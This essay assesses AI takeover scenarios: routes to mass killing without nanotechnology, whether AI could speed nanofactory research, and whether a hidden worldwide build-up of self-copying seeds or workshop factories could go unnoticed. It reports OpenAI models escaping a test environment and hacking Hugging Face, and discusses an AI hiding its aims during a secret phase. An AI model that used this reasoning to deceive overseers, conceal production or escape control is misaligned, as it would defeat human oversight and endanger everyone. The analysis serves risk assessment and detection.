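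Turchin wrote his essay partly because many people think superintelligence and nanotechnology are each improbable, and the combination even more so. He therefore asks whether an AI could still kill everyone if nanotechnology didn't work and no AI were vastly more intelligent than people. He concludes that it could, as long as it had robots to replace human workers.

The table gives a rough assessment of how well each alternative could do the nanofactory's three jobs.

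| Route | Attack | Industry without people | Speed and surprise | Cost in time and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Could kill most people, perhaps not all | No | Partly | Weeks or months to spread, and an outbreak is visible |
| Nuclear war | Severe, but many might survive | No, and it would destroy much of what exists | Yes, once the AI has access | Long preparation to gain access |
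| Deliberate climate change | Possibly, if extreme | No | No | Years, with measurable effects |
| Drone swarm | Yes, with enough drones | No | Partly | Large-scale production before the attack |
| Robot factories built openly | Only by making weapons or heating the planet | Yes | Only if the AI hides its aims | Years of public growth |
| One captured country | Yes, by combining weapons | Yes | Partly | A year or more of hidden construction |

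Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change in a 2025 report on extinction. They could not rule out extinction, but thought it would be extremely difficult to bring about. An AI would have to aim for extinction, gain control of important physical systems, deceive people for long enough to succeed, and be able to keep running without human maintenance, which none of the three methods would help it do.

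ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press survey, gives RAND's conclusions on two of the three scenarios. RAND found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because their command systems have strict safeguards. This could change if governments made AI part of their decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. RAND also thought progress in AI could transform the design of artificial pathogens, but in its scenario for a biological attack, people were still in charge of carrying it out.

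MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that without large defensive preparations, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. That would still leave many survivors, and an AI without robots would lose the people who kept it running. Disease could therefore be one part of a longer plan, as in the story of Sable, but an AI that wanted to survive could not rely on it alone.

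Sources disagree about how deadly a nuclear war would be. The Associated Press describes a "nuclear winter", in which the aftermath of the explosions could devastate life on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic winter is unlikely even after a full exchange of today's weapons, but that it would be much more likely if a larger industry made arsenals many times bigger. Either way, a nuclear war would wreck power grids and data centres, so an AI that started one would need its own protected industry.

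MacAskill and Moorhouse list atomically precise manufacturing alongside engineered diseases, drone swarms and larger nuclear arsenals as a danger that rapid technical progress might bring. They note that it could also produce the other weapons on the list. This makes it more a faster and cheaper way to get those weapons than an alternative to them.

Their example of a drone swarm illustrates the difference. They calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and infer that someone could build such a swarm quickly and secretly. They count the 4 by 4 by 2 centimetre space each drone needs as 16 cubic centimetres, but it is 32, so ten billion drones would need about 320,000 cubic metres, more than the hangar's 260,000. This hardly affects the point about storage, but drones that can be stored in a small space can't necessarily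 be made in one. If each drone weighed 10 grams, ten billion would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and somebody would have to make all their motors, batteries and chips. A nanofactory could in theory do this from a small site. An ordinary manufacturer would need many suppliers and workers, any of whom might ask what the drones were for.

### Industry without nanofactories

Robots could supply the industrial base, and people might build them willingly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot could work about five times as many hours as a person who earns $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would earn $225,000 a year and pay for itself in a little over five months. If owners spent all these earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double every few months. At one doubling every six months, a thousandfold increase would take five years. Growth would begin slowly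 because people would have to build the first robots.

An AI that waited for people to give it control of factories and robots would have to hide its plans for them, but not the factories themselves. Hiding its intentions is also the AI's main task in Bostrom's secret phase. Turchin suggests that a takeover in a fully robotised world, with a robot in every home, might have all the advantages he attributes to nanotechnology. But the AI would have to behave well for years while people inspected it, replaced it with newer systems and decided how much control to give it.

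Heat from a large enough industry might make a separate attack unnecessary. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, if fusion power stations produced half as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, their heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Human energy production is now about 0.01 percent of that sunlight, so it would have to grow 5,000-fold, or a little over twelve doublings. If production doubled every year, people would have about twelve years to see the danger and stop it, assuming they still had the power to do so.

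In Turchin's own scenario, the AI starts with one country to preserve some secrecy. It gains control of the government and rules through human figureheads. It then spends about a year building a robotic industry, much of it underground, before attacking the rest of the world with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. Chip factories are the main difficulty, as they are for other large machines that copy themselves. Turchin also admits that the delay before the attack would give rival AI systems time to take over other countries.

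Turchin's timetable looks too short. He says the industry must grow to a size comparable to the world economy. If the captured country began with 5 percent of the world's industry, that would take 4.3 doublings. To finish in a year, the industry would have to double every 12 weeks, and with Forethought's initial doubling time of a year it would need more than four years. But he may also overestimate how much industry the AI needs. A much smaller base could be enough if it made its own chips and power equipment and could survive retaliation, although the AI would still need a complete set of factories.

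Turchin points out that an AI could rule the world without robots by forcing people to work for it, or kill everyone without robots if it did not mind being destroyed too. Neither requires a nanofactory. But an AI that intends to kill everyone and survive needs an industry that can run without people, and nanofactories are the only route discussed here that might provide one in days or weeks. If nanofactories don't work, such an AI needs years of open growth or a long secret project, which gives people more time to discover its intentions.

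### The scenarios of 2026

The public debate of 2026 began with technologies more familiar than nanofactories. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) opens with news reports of AI systems that broke into computers, created viruses not found in nature and told scientists how to make biological weapons. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports that people in the AI industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The survey on ABC News puts nuclear war and engineered disease first, and adds that many AI researchers worry more about people using AI to destroy their enemies than about AI deciding to end humanity.

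One incident Klare describes resembles the beginning of Bostrom's secret phase. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The incident is evidence that AI systems can get past technical barriers. But the models needed only software to do this, so the incident is little evidence about whether AI systems could obtain an industry of their own.

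Leading with nanofactories also has a practical drawback. *For FAI*, a post about how the case for AI safety sounds to physicists, warns that people who invoke unproven physical technology without a detailed explanation look like cranks. The physicists this puts off may be the ones the field most needs to recruit. Familiar scenarios have not convinced everyone either. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, told the Associated Press that such arguments are "sci-fi" and that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment.

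Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach to safety, admitted that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". A listener who asks how an AI would kill everyone can easily believe in an engineered disease, but may then ask who would run the power stations. A nanofactory would remove the AI's need for human workers, but nobody has built one.

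## Could AI shorten the research from decades to years?

The 2023 review of mechanosynthesis guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the pace of research then. But the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two (quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, 2026).

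Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard each technology is to develop. It suggests choosing one technology, stating what the AI systems can do, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. It could think of only one public study that does this, which is about solar power.

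### The case for a short path

AI could greatly increase the amount of thinking that goes into research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI systems match the total research effort of human scientists, their effort will grow at least fivefold a year for a decade, a total increase of about ten-millionfold. In its faster scenario, the increase is a hundred trillionfold.

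AIs doing this research would also have advantages that no human team has. They could think much faster than people, spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem, and be expert in many sciences at once. This breadth would help with a nanofactory because the chemistry of a tool affects the design of the arm that holds it, and the arm affects the cooling and the computers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs experiments as well as thought. But if laboratory time were scarce and thinking plentiful, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI systems could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. At first, people would run the remaining experiments under AI direction, many at a time, and robots could take over later.

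Better planning might save a lot of time. Philip Moriarty's group spent ten months on a diamond surface, and an adviser who had foreseen how hard diamond is to image could have saved it that time.

AlphaFold is the best precedent for replacing experiments with computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it predicted as many protein structures in one year as experimenters would have worked out in 80.

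A designer only has to find one design with a wide margin for error, not predict everything correctly. Blue and colleagues chose a bond for the redesigned tool that their calculations put about 44 zeptojoules above the old one, and the tool removed silicon in every trial. An AI system might propose thousands of such changes and discard most of them by calculation, leaving chemists to make only the most promising.

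### The case for a long path

Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for more than a very small number of atoms, so chemists use approximations. Most simulations of mechanosynthesis use density functional theory, whose computing time usually grows as the cube of the number of atoms. For coupled-cluster theory, a more accurate standard method, it grows as the seventh power. A computer a thousand times as powerful could handle ten times as many atoms with density functional theory, but only 2.7 times as many with coupled-cluster theory. Machine-learning models can approximate these calculations in much less computing time, but they also reproduce the calculations' errors, and they can fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data.

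Small errors in the calculated energy matter because the ratio of right to wrong outcomes depends exponentially on energy. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if it is within about 7 zeptojoules per molecule. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio about fivefold, and an error three times as large changes it about 150-fold.

Calculated bond strengths alone did not predict the usual result when CBN, the Ottawa company, placed carbon on silicon. The placement required a germanium bond to break before another bond. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond was stronger by about 10 zeptojoules, and Blue and colleagues calculated a difference of about 5, but on hydrogen-coated silicon the germanium bond usually broke first. A designer can avoid such small differences by choosing reactions with wide energy margins, but a factory needs many reactions,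 and some may not have them.

Other faults have causes that nobody thought to simulate. Cowie and colleagues made 351 attempts to place carbon, and 11 of these each produced a one-off result that the team could not explain. Another unwanted product appeared repeatedly. The team has two possible explanations for it but needs more experiments to choose between them.

Experiments also take time, because people have to order parts, prepare samples and repair instruments. A change that takes a second on a computer can take weeks in a laboratory. To change one atom in their tool, for example, Blue and colleagues had to synthesise a new molecule and check its structure.

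Reliability is especially slow to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reaction fails less than once in a trillion times, an experimenter needs about three trillion trials without a failure. One of the arms described in *Nanosystems*, at a million operations a second, could run them in 35 days. At one trial a minute, they would take 5.7 million years. A direct test therefore needs the kind of machine that the research is supposed to produce. Engineers could instead raise the temperature to provoke more errors and then extrapolate, but that works only if the same kinds of error occur at both temperatures.

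The same problem affects the whole project, because engineers have to build each generation of tools with the one before. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes Drexler saying in 2022 that researchers were still "building tools that will enable us to build tools". Phoenix's plan for getting from one fabricator to a factory requires about 60 devices, built in succession. If each took a month to debug, that stage alone would take five years, however quickly the devices were designed.

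### How much could an AI learn from existing papers?

A commenter on LessWrong argued that a superintelligence could not skip the experiments by reading published papers. The papers come from laboratories with different equipment and technicians, and many accounts of the nanoscale world are consistent with such weak data. A superintelligence might be able to list all these accounts, but it would not know which was true.

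Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point. An experiment with two possible outcomes can at best halve the number of equally likely explanations, so choosing between a thousand of them takes at least ten such experiments on average, however well the experimenter reasons. A human team might need hundreds because it chose less informative experiments or misread some of the results.

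The argument is weaker where scientists already know the underlying laws. Quantum mechanics applies to arrangements of atoms that nobody has made, so a good enough calculation can provide information that is in no paper. But the calculation cannot show which atoms are at the end of a particular needle, or what has contaminated a particular vacuum chamber. The commenter's argument is therefore stronger for making a design work in a laboratory than for drawing the design.

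### A million superintelligences

The physicist who wrote the 2023 review debated these questions with a commenter. The commenter agreed that human scientists were unlikely to build a nanofactory soon, but thought the right question was whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years.

| Question | Commenter | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Is a diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
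| Is something of the kind possible in any material? | 95% | Above 95% |
| Would a million superintelligences produce some powerful nanofactory? | About 50% | Thought not, but gave no number |
| Would it be a diamondoid one? | About 5% | Gave no number |

The two meant slightly different things in the second row. The commenter meant a programmable factory far more impressive than ordinary life, while the physicist meant a self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria and did not know how much more. They also disagreed sharply about diamondoid. But both thought that if such a machine is possible, a galaxy full of superintelligences could almost certainly build it in a million years. Their main disagreement was therefore about how many experiments the work would need and how quickly anyone could do them on Earth.

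The physicist expected experiments to be the bottleneck and saw two ways to run them, both slow. AI systems that relied on human laboratory workers would have to work at a human pace. An automated laboratory could replace the workers, but people would have to build it first, which would probably take more than a few years. The commenter replied that people would only do the physical work for the AI, so the work need not go at the usual human pace, and that an obedient nation might build the laboratory in a year or two. The commenter was not assuming secrecy, and admitted it would make the project considerably harder.

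The commenter also suggested reasoning about the unknown amount of research needed by starting with everything people have done so far and giving each tenfold increase a 5 percent chance of being enough if the earlier ones were not. On those numbers, a thousandfold increase would have a 14 percent chance of success and a millionfold increase 26 percent. Reaching 50 percent would take more than 13 tenfold increases. The 5 percent was only an example, but it shows how much the commenter's overall estimate depends on what counts as research. MacAskill and Moorhouse's faster scenario provides that much extra thinking within a decade, but nobody could increase the number of experiments nearly as much.

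Finally, the commenter compared the physicist to someone in 1600 who dismissed cars and aircraft because nobody then could build them. The physicist answered that forecasting a wait of at least 100 years would have been correct. The commenter replied that the world economy then took about 600 years to double, compared with about 20 now, so 100 years in 1600 would correspond to about three today. This is a good reason not to assume research will continue at its present pace. But economic growth also gave inventors more workers, materials and instruments, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra thinking alone could achieve.

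### A simple model of the speed-up

Suppose AI makes the thinking in a research project a thousand times faster, but experiments only three times faster. If experiments take a share e of the original time, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − e)/1000 + e/3)

If experiments take half the original time, the project goes about six times faster. Once the thinking takes almost no time, speeding it up further hardly helps, which is a consequence of Amdahl's law in computer science. If the thinking went a million times faster instead of a thousand, the project would still go about six times faster.

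An AI system could also plan so well that it needed fewer experiments. The table applies the model to a project that would otherwise take 60 years, first with all the experiments and then with a tenth of them.

| Share of original time spent on experiments | Time with all the experiments | Time with a tenth of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 3 months |
| 50% | 10 years | 1 year |
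| 90% | 18 years | Under 2 years |

In the middle row, avoiding nine out of ten experiments shortens a decade to a year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the question that the physicist and the commenter disagreed about. Nobody has measured what share of the time experiments would take or how many of them an AI could avoid.

The threefold figure is also an assumption. With enough money, a laboratory could run a hundred independent experiments at once and finish them in a hundredth of the time. Parallel work saves much less time when developing a chain of tools, because each tool has to work before anyone can build the next.

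MacAskill and Moorhouse use a more optimistic model, in which extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. With a thousand times the thinking and three times the physical resources, progress in their model is about 48 times faster at first. They also tried a more pessimistic version, in which researchers first do the tasks that can run in parallel, then wait for experiments that must be done one after another. In that version, ten million times the research effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that under those assumptions it is no longer clear that AI would bring a century of progress in a decade.

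They still think such rapid progress is more likely than not. One of their reasons is that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere. That may be true of technology as a whole, but it doesn't help with a particular machine whose experiments are slow.

### What AI has contributed so far

AI has helped most with protein design, the first step in Drexler's plan. Protein design was very difficult for decades, but in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an essay first sent out in March 2024, Drexler writes that this obstacle "has melted away". He credits AlphaFold and newer AI models that generate protein designs.

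AlphaFold, however, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. Mechanosynthesis has no such collection. CBN's three main experimental papers report 739 attempts in total, nearly all on a few kinds of site on silicon. An AI system could learn from simulated reactions instead, but its predictions would be only as accurate as the simulations.

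AI systems can already propose new materials. MatterGen, a model that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, designs crystals to have properties the user specifies. When a laboratory made one, its stiffness was within 20 percent of the target. That is impressive for a new material, but a chemist can make a crystal by heating its ingredients together. A nanofactory part would need a specific arrangement of atoms that no such process produces.

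Automated laboratories can also work quickly, but their results can be wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots mix and heat powders, reported making dozens of new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the software had misidentified known materials as new. A similar mistake could happen in mechanosynthesis, where researchers identify most products by comparing blurred images with simulated ones. Because each step depends on the last, one such mistake could ruin the steps that follow.

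AI is promising for microscope work because much of it is repetitive. Moriarty has suggested that machine learning could classify images, repair the needle and position atoms, much as the Oak Ridge system already does with molecules. MIT's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) describes algorithms that aim an electron beam to within a few thousandths of a nanometre to move columns of atoms inside a solid. The beam reaches deeper than scanning tunnelling microscopes, which work at the surface, but it rearranges atoms already in the crystal rather than building with new ones.

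Software might run a microscope day and night if it could read the image CBN's operators take after each approach and choose the next step. A laboratory that now uses its microscope 40 hours a week would then get about four times as much work from it, close to the threefold speed-up in the model.

There is little sign that AI drove CBN's own results. The tool that Barrera and colleagues used follows a design approach that is many years old. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to sort their images. They used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to imitate reviewers' comments on their draft, but state that AI wrote none of the text and drew none of the figures. Cowie and colleagues do not credit AI in their paper on placing carbon. The company's staff may have used AI for routine jobs such as programming, but the recent progress seems to have come mainly from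 chemists and microscopists. It is therefore not evidence that AI has already shortened the research, and most of whatever AI can add is still to come.

### Drexler and Jones on AI

Drexler now predicts that design will again be the bottleneck and that AI will determine how fast the field moves. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". In his 2024 essay, he wrote that the chain of developments from protein engineering to a factory "remains long" and passes through several generations of materials and devices.

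In 2025 he announced a free program for designing and simulating molecular machines. His post, *MSEP*, says the path from today's proteins to a self-assembled "molecular 3D printer" is clear in outline, and that many routes lead on from there, though nobody has described any in detail. He expects the barriers to fall when AI becomes capable enough, but neither the essay nor the post gives a date.

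The program also shows why good design software is not enough. A user can draw a gear atom by atom and watch it turn, but no existing chemistry can make it. Drexler warns that beginners can easily draw structures for which the simulation is invalid and not notice. More capable AI could help with both problems, but someone would still have to find out in a laboratory which designs can be made.

Richard Jones is more doubtful. In *The slow road to digital matter*, he considers three explanations for the slow progress: hostile scientific politics, practical difficulty and a mistaken concept. He rejects the first because American disputes did not constrain other countries, and asks why, if the technology were easy to build, China would not have built it by now. He writes that if politics were the only obstacle, AI might plausibly remove it, but if Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology,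 it is "not clear that AI will help".

His conclusion applies mainly to Drexler's stiff, dry machinery. A capable AI system would not be limited to that design, and might discover sooner than people that it should use soft materials instead. The resulting machinery could be very useful in medicine but still lack the speed and range of products that the argument for catastrophe depends on.

Past forecasts are a reason for caution about any date. According to Yudkowsky, Drexler suggested in 1995 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2015, and Yudkowsky himself guessed in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that it would arrive around 2025. All three were wrong, but they were forecasting mostly human research, and AI may now change the pace of that research.

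Drexler also doubts that one AI system would have the new technology to itself. In his 2018 talk, he expected people to use many AI services for research and assumed that rival states would have comparable technology. If AI sped up everyone's work equally, it would shorten the leader's lead. A project two years ahead of its nearest rival would be only four months ahead if both went six times faster. Four months would still be a long time if the first factory could double every day, but if each doubling took a month, it would allow only four.

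## Could a hidden worldwide build-up escape notice?

An AI system that people could still switch off would need to keep its factories secret until they were ready. In Bostrom's scenario, it hides them all over the world at once by scattering seeds that later grow into nanofactories. Such a plan has three stages, each of which would leave different traces: research and construction of the first machine, dispersal around the world, and rapid growth.

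### Research and the first machine

According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix thought a secret government programme might succeed in as little as ten years and give no warning. A secret programme can sometimes be detected when leading scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that a bomb project must be under way. A nanofactory programme might not give this sign, because Phoenix thought it would need physicists and chemists, but not famous ones.

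A physicist who reviewed mechanosynthesis in 2023 missed the related work at CBN, an Ottawa company. If a careful specialist can overlook a company that isn't hiding, a secret project might well escape attention.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* is more hopeful. It considers warning signs very likely, such as the formation of commercial research groups. One such group, CBN, already exists, but that gives little idea of how close anyone is to a factory. There is also no agreed list of further signs. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on how anyone would develop the technology, so an intelligence agency would not know which purchases to watch.

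Early research can be very small. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* counts 25 participants at 13 institutions in 2010, and values their time and equipment at about $800,000 a year. But in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expected a serious project to build a whole factory to cost billions of dollars, and expected the cost to rise steeply for anyone who tried to finish a few years before everyone else. An AI system with a long lead would therefore be doing the work when it was most expensive.

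Working faster would also make a build-up harder to hide. One low-temperature microscope in a university basement attracts no attention. An AI running a hundred experiments at once would need about a hundred of these instruments, which only a few specialist firms make, as well as chemists to supply the tool molecules and technicians to repair the equipment. The protein route needs supplies that are more commonplace, since thousands of laboratories order DNA by post. Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that shutting down DNA synthesis laboratories could be part of a last line of defence, but a government would have to suspect something before taking such a drastic step.

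Failed trials would reveal little to anyone outside the laboratory. A failed reaction leaves a spoilt sample in a vacuum chamber, with no explosion or radioactive dust. The people doing the work are a greater risk to the secret, even if each of them knows only a small part of it.

Phoenix's factory would fit under a desk, and a seed could be smaller still. A cube of diamond one micrometre wide, about the volume of a common gut bacterium, contains 176 billion atoms, 2,500 times as many as in Freitas's smallest replicator. But Phoenix's 100-gigabyte design file for a full factory would hold more than four bits for every atom in the cube, so a seed that small would need a far more compact blueprint. This is possible for a living cell, since the gut bacterium's genome would fit in about 1.2 megabytes.

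### Scattering the seeds

The Earth's surface, including the oceans, covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Diamond has a density of about 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre, so a diamond seed of one cubic micrometre weighs about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. One seed for every square metre of the planet would weigh less than 2 kilograms in total.

Getting a seed into nearly every square metre would take more than an average of one per square metre. At that average, if the seeds fell at random, about 37 percent of the squares would receive none. With an average of 14, only about one square in a million would be empty, and the seeds would still weigh only 25 kilograms in total. Wind and rain would make the real pattern much patchier, but a planner could release a hundred times as many seeds and still need only a couple of lorries to carry them.

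Nobody would see the seeds arrive. Freitas gives a figure of about 21 trillion oxygen-using bacteria per cubic metre of topsoil, so an inspector would have to find one seed among about a trillion bacteria in the top five centimetres of each square metre. Seeds in the air would be hidden among dust. If one seed for every square metre of the Earth's surface were floating in the atmosphere, there would be one in about every 8,500 cubic metres of air. Quiet country air has about 20 million dust particles per cubic metre, or about 170 billion for every seed.

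Freitas proposed continuous sampling of land, sea and air, but he expected tiny robots to do much of it. Existing methods are a poor substitute. Genetic sequencing, for example, would miss a machine that contained no DNA.

### Growing to a gram

If each seed has to grow into a one-gram factory, its mass must increase 285 billion times, which takes about 38 doublings. The factories worldwide would then weigh a total of 510 million tonnes.

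Mass and energy alone do not rule out a hidden worldwide build-up. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the figure Freitas uses for wasteful chemistry, building one gram per square metre takes 100 kilojoules per square metre, or 1.2 watts per square metre if spread evenly over a day. Sunlight at ground level averages about 180 watts per square metre over day and night, so a collector covering the whole square at 10 percent efficiency would gather enough energy in a little over an hour and a half.

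But both of these times are too short for a real seed. Exponential growth uses half of its energy in the last doubling, so machines that doubled every 38 minutes to finish in a day would draw about 22 watts per square metre during that doubling, more than the 18 that the collector could supply. A new seed can also catch only the light that falls on its own square micrometre, rather than on a collector a metre wide. At 10 percent capture, it would need about 5.4 hours to gather the energy for one copy. If all the copies lay in the light without shading one another, 38 doublings would take 8.6 days. At the 3 to 15 hours per copy that Freitas gives for a slightly larger solar-powered machine, they would take 5 to 23 days.

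Thinner machines would grow faster because they would have more surface area per unit of mass, but they would also cover more ground and be easier to see. The table shows the build-up from cube-shaped seeds over 8.6 days.

| Doublings | Mass per square metre | Mass worldwide | Soil bacteria per machine | Ground covered | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 trillionths of a gram | 1.8 kg | 1 trillion | Almost none | 8.6 days |
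| 18 | 1 millionth of a gram | 470 tonnes | 4 million | Almost none | 4.5 days |
| 28 | 1 milligram | 480,000 tonnes | 4,000 | 0.03% | 54 hours |
| 33 | 30 milligrams | 15 million tonnes | 120 | 1% | 27 hours |
| 38 | 1 gram | 490 million tonnes | 4 | 27% | None |

For about six days, the build-up would be almost impossible to notice. Then a biologist looking at a few thousand soil bacteria might see one machine among them. During the last day the machines would form a visible film, and any that had settled on solar panels would block more than a quarter of the light. Solar farms record their output continuously, so operators on every continent would see it fall within hours of one another.

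Heat would be a weaker clue than in Freitas's calculations for grey goo, where replicators release energy stored in living things, whereas the sunlight these machines absorbed would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Their demand for carbon would also be hard to measure. A gram of carbon per square metre, if it all came from the air, would lower the concentration of carbon dioxide by about a quarter of one part per million, out of more than 420.

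The quantity of dust would be hard to miss. In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) expected a planet overrun by replicators to look to astronomers something like a dust storm with grains all the same size. They note that winds carry about a billion tonnes of sand out of the Sahara each year. The seeds would produce half as much material in little more than a week, most of it on the final day.

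### What the estimate leaves out

These figures come from a model in which a seed is a box that turns sunlight into copies of itself. Building a seed that worked outdoors would be much harder than powering it.

Mechanosynthesis needs a sealed, clean interior, which would be much harder to maintain outdoors. In ordinary air, gas molecules hit each atom of an exposed surface more than a hundred million times a second, and a fifth of them are oxygen. A seed would have to take in purified material and release a complete copy without letting any air inside. Gubrud, who was optimistic about the technology, expected early systems to need vats of fluid or some other controlled environment.

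A seed would also have to make its own feedstock. A nanofactory would be supplied with natural gas, propane or acetylene, plus small amounts of other simple chemicals, but a seed would have to start with carbon dioxide and water from the air. Freitas gives about 33 megajoules per kilogram as the energy needed to turn carbon dioxide into diamond. No improvement in design can lower that minimum, so even a perfectly efficient seed would still need about a third of the energy the estimate assumes. Drexler's minimum of 0.1 megajoules doesn't apply to a machine that starts with these materials.

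Other elements would be available only in some places. Soil has plenty of silicon, for example, but clean polar ice has almost none. A single design for the whole planet would have to use only elements found everywhere, while using different designs for different environments would require several rounds of development. The designer would also want to test prototypes in deserts, forests and seawater, where someone might collect a failed one in a sample.

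Sunlight would damage the machines as well as power them. A graphite shield as thick as the one on Freitas's airborne replicators, about 215 nanometres, would leave only 19 percent of a one-micrometre cube's volume for machinery if it covered every side. Rain would wash some seeds into drains and rivers, and dust or leaves would bury others. If a fifth of the machines were lost in every copying cycle, the population would grow 1.6-fold per cycle instead of doubling, and would need 56 cycles instead of 38 to reach the same size.

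The survivors would grow at very different speeds. Under a dense forest that let through 2 percent of the light, one doubling would take 11 days and the whole process more than a year. Seeds near the poles might get no sunlight for months. The machines in sunny, open places would therefore be conspicuous long before those in the shade were ready, unless they stopped growing while they were still sparse and waited.

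Coordination would be difficult. A built-in clock could start an attack everywhere at the same moment, but it couldn't make every seed ready by then. Suppose one group of seeds doubles 10 percent faster than average and another 10 percent slower. When the average group has completed 38 doublings, the faster one will have about 200 times the mass of the slower one. The copies on each square metre would also have to gather and assemble themselves into a factory. The AI would need signals to learn that people had found a seed or to change the date of the attack. The seeds would then need receivers, and somebody might intercept the transmissions.

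None of this proves such a seed is impossible. Bacteria live in soil, seawater and ice, and some survive long journeys through the air. But no species both thrives in all these places and builds diamond machinery in a vacuum, as such a seed would have to.

### Factories in ordinary buildings

A less extreme plan would use a few thousand factories in rented workshops, garages and storerooms. The buildings would keep out the weather, suppliers would provide clean feedstock, and the AI could send instructions over the internet. The plan would need only the enclosed kind of factory that Drexler and Phoenix described.

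The first factory could make the rest. Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* quotes Mike Treder, Phoenix's colleague, predicting that each tabletop factory could make ten thousand more "pretty quickly". A limited electricity supply would slow this down. Phoenix's design gives off about 200 kilowatts at full speed, so with a 20-kilowatt supply it could run at only a tenth of full speed and would take about four days to copy itself. Twelve doublings would produce 4,096 factories in about seven weeks, if somebody delivered each new one to its own building and connected it.

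At $1,000 a month per building, rent would total about $4 million a month, which a rich company or an AI that had made money online could easily afford. Together, the sites would use about 80 megawatts, less than some single data centres use.

The network's output would depend heavily on its energy efficiency. The ten billion insect-sized drones in the earlier example would weigh 100,000 tonnes in total. Making that much material would take 4,000 factories about 20 years at Phoenix's energy use, four years at Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram, and eight weeks at the figure in *Nanosystems*. Each of the most efficient factories would use about half a tonne of propane and make more than 400 kilograms of goods a day, and a small workshop could not easily explain that many deliveries. Phoenix's factory would use only about 4 kilograms of propane a day, but its long production run would give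 people many more chances to find it.

Even a small risk of discovery at each site adds up. If each site had a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered each month, 4,000 sites would have a 47 percent chance of all staying secret for eight weeks and practically no chance of doing so for four years. At one in a million a month, they would have an 83 percent chance of lasting four years. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody knows how often a landlord, an electrician or a fire inspector would look inside.

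### Detection and response

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for searching for secret production. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) list four methods often considered most promising for verifying disarmament without entering a site: satellite imagery, wide-area environmental monitoring, detection from a distance, and perimeter surveillance. These methods suit nanofactories less well, because a nanofactory might release only warm air and water, without the distinctive radioactive materials that nuclear production can release. Perimeter surveillance also requires inspectors to know where the site is.

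| Method | Seeds outdoors | Factories in buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Useful only near the end | Little use |
| Heat sensing | Weak signal | Useful if neighbouring buildings are cooler |
| Soil, air and water samples | Best chance of a warning before the last day | Useful only if something leaks |
| Electricity and fuel records | No use | Probably the best method |
| Informers and financial records | Useful during research | Useful throughout |

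Police have already used electricity records and thermal cameras to find buildings that use too much power, such as indoor cannabis farms. In 2001, however, the US Supreme Court ruled that they generally need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a home. Twenty kilowatts would be suspicious in a flat but normal in a restaurant or a small server room. An AI might also break into an electricity company's computers and alter its records, but this would not hide the heat from a thermal camera.

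If officials found one hidden factory, they could use its power use and suppliers to look for others like it, then cut off their electricity and gas. But they would have to find nearly all of them. In a study of how to detect secret nuclear weapons and production, the US National Academies write that the simplest way for a state to cheat is to move some weapons to a hidden site and leave them out of its declaration. Unlike hidden weapons, nanofactories could copy themselves, so ten survivors could replace a network of 4,000 in fewer than nine doublings, or about five weeks if each doubling took four days.

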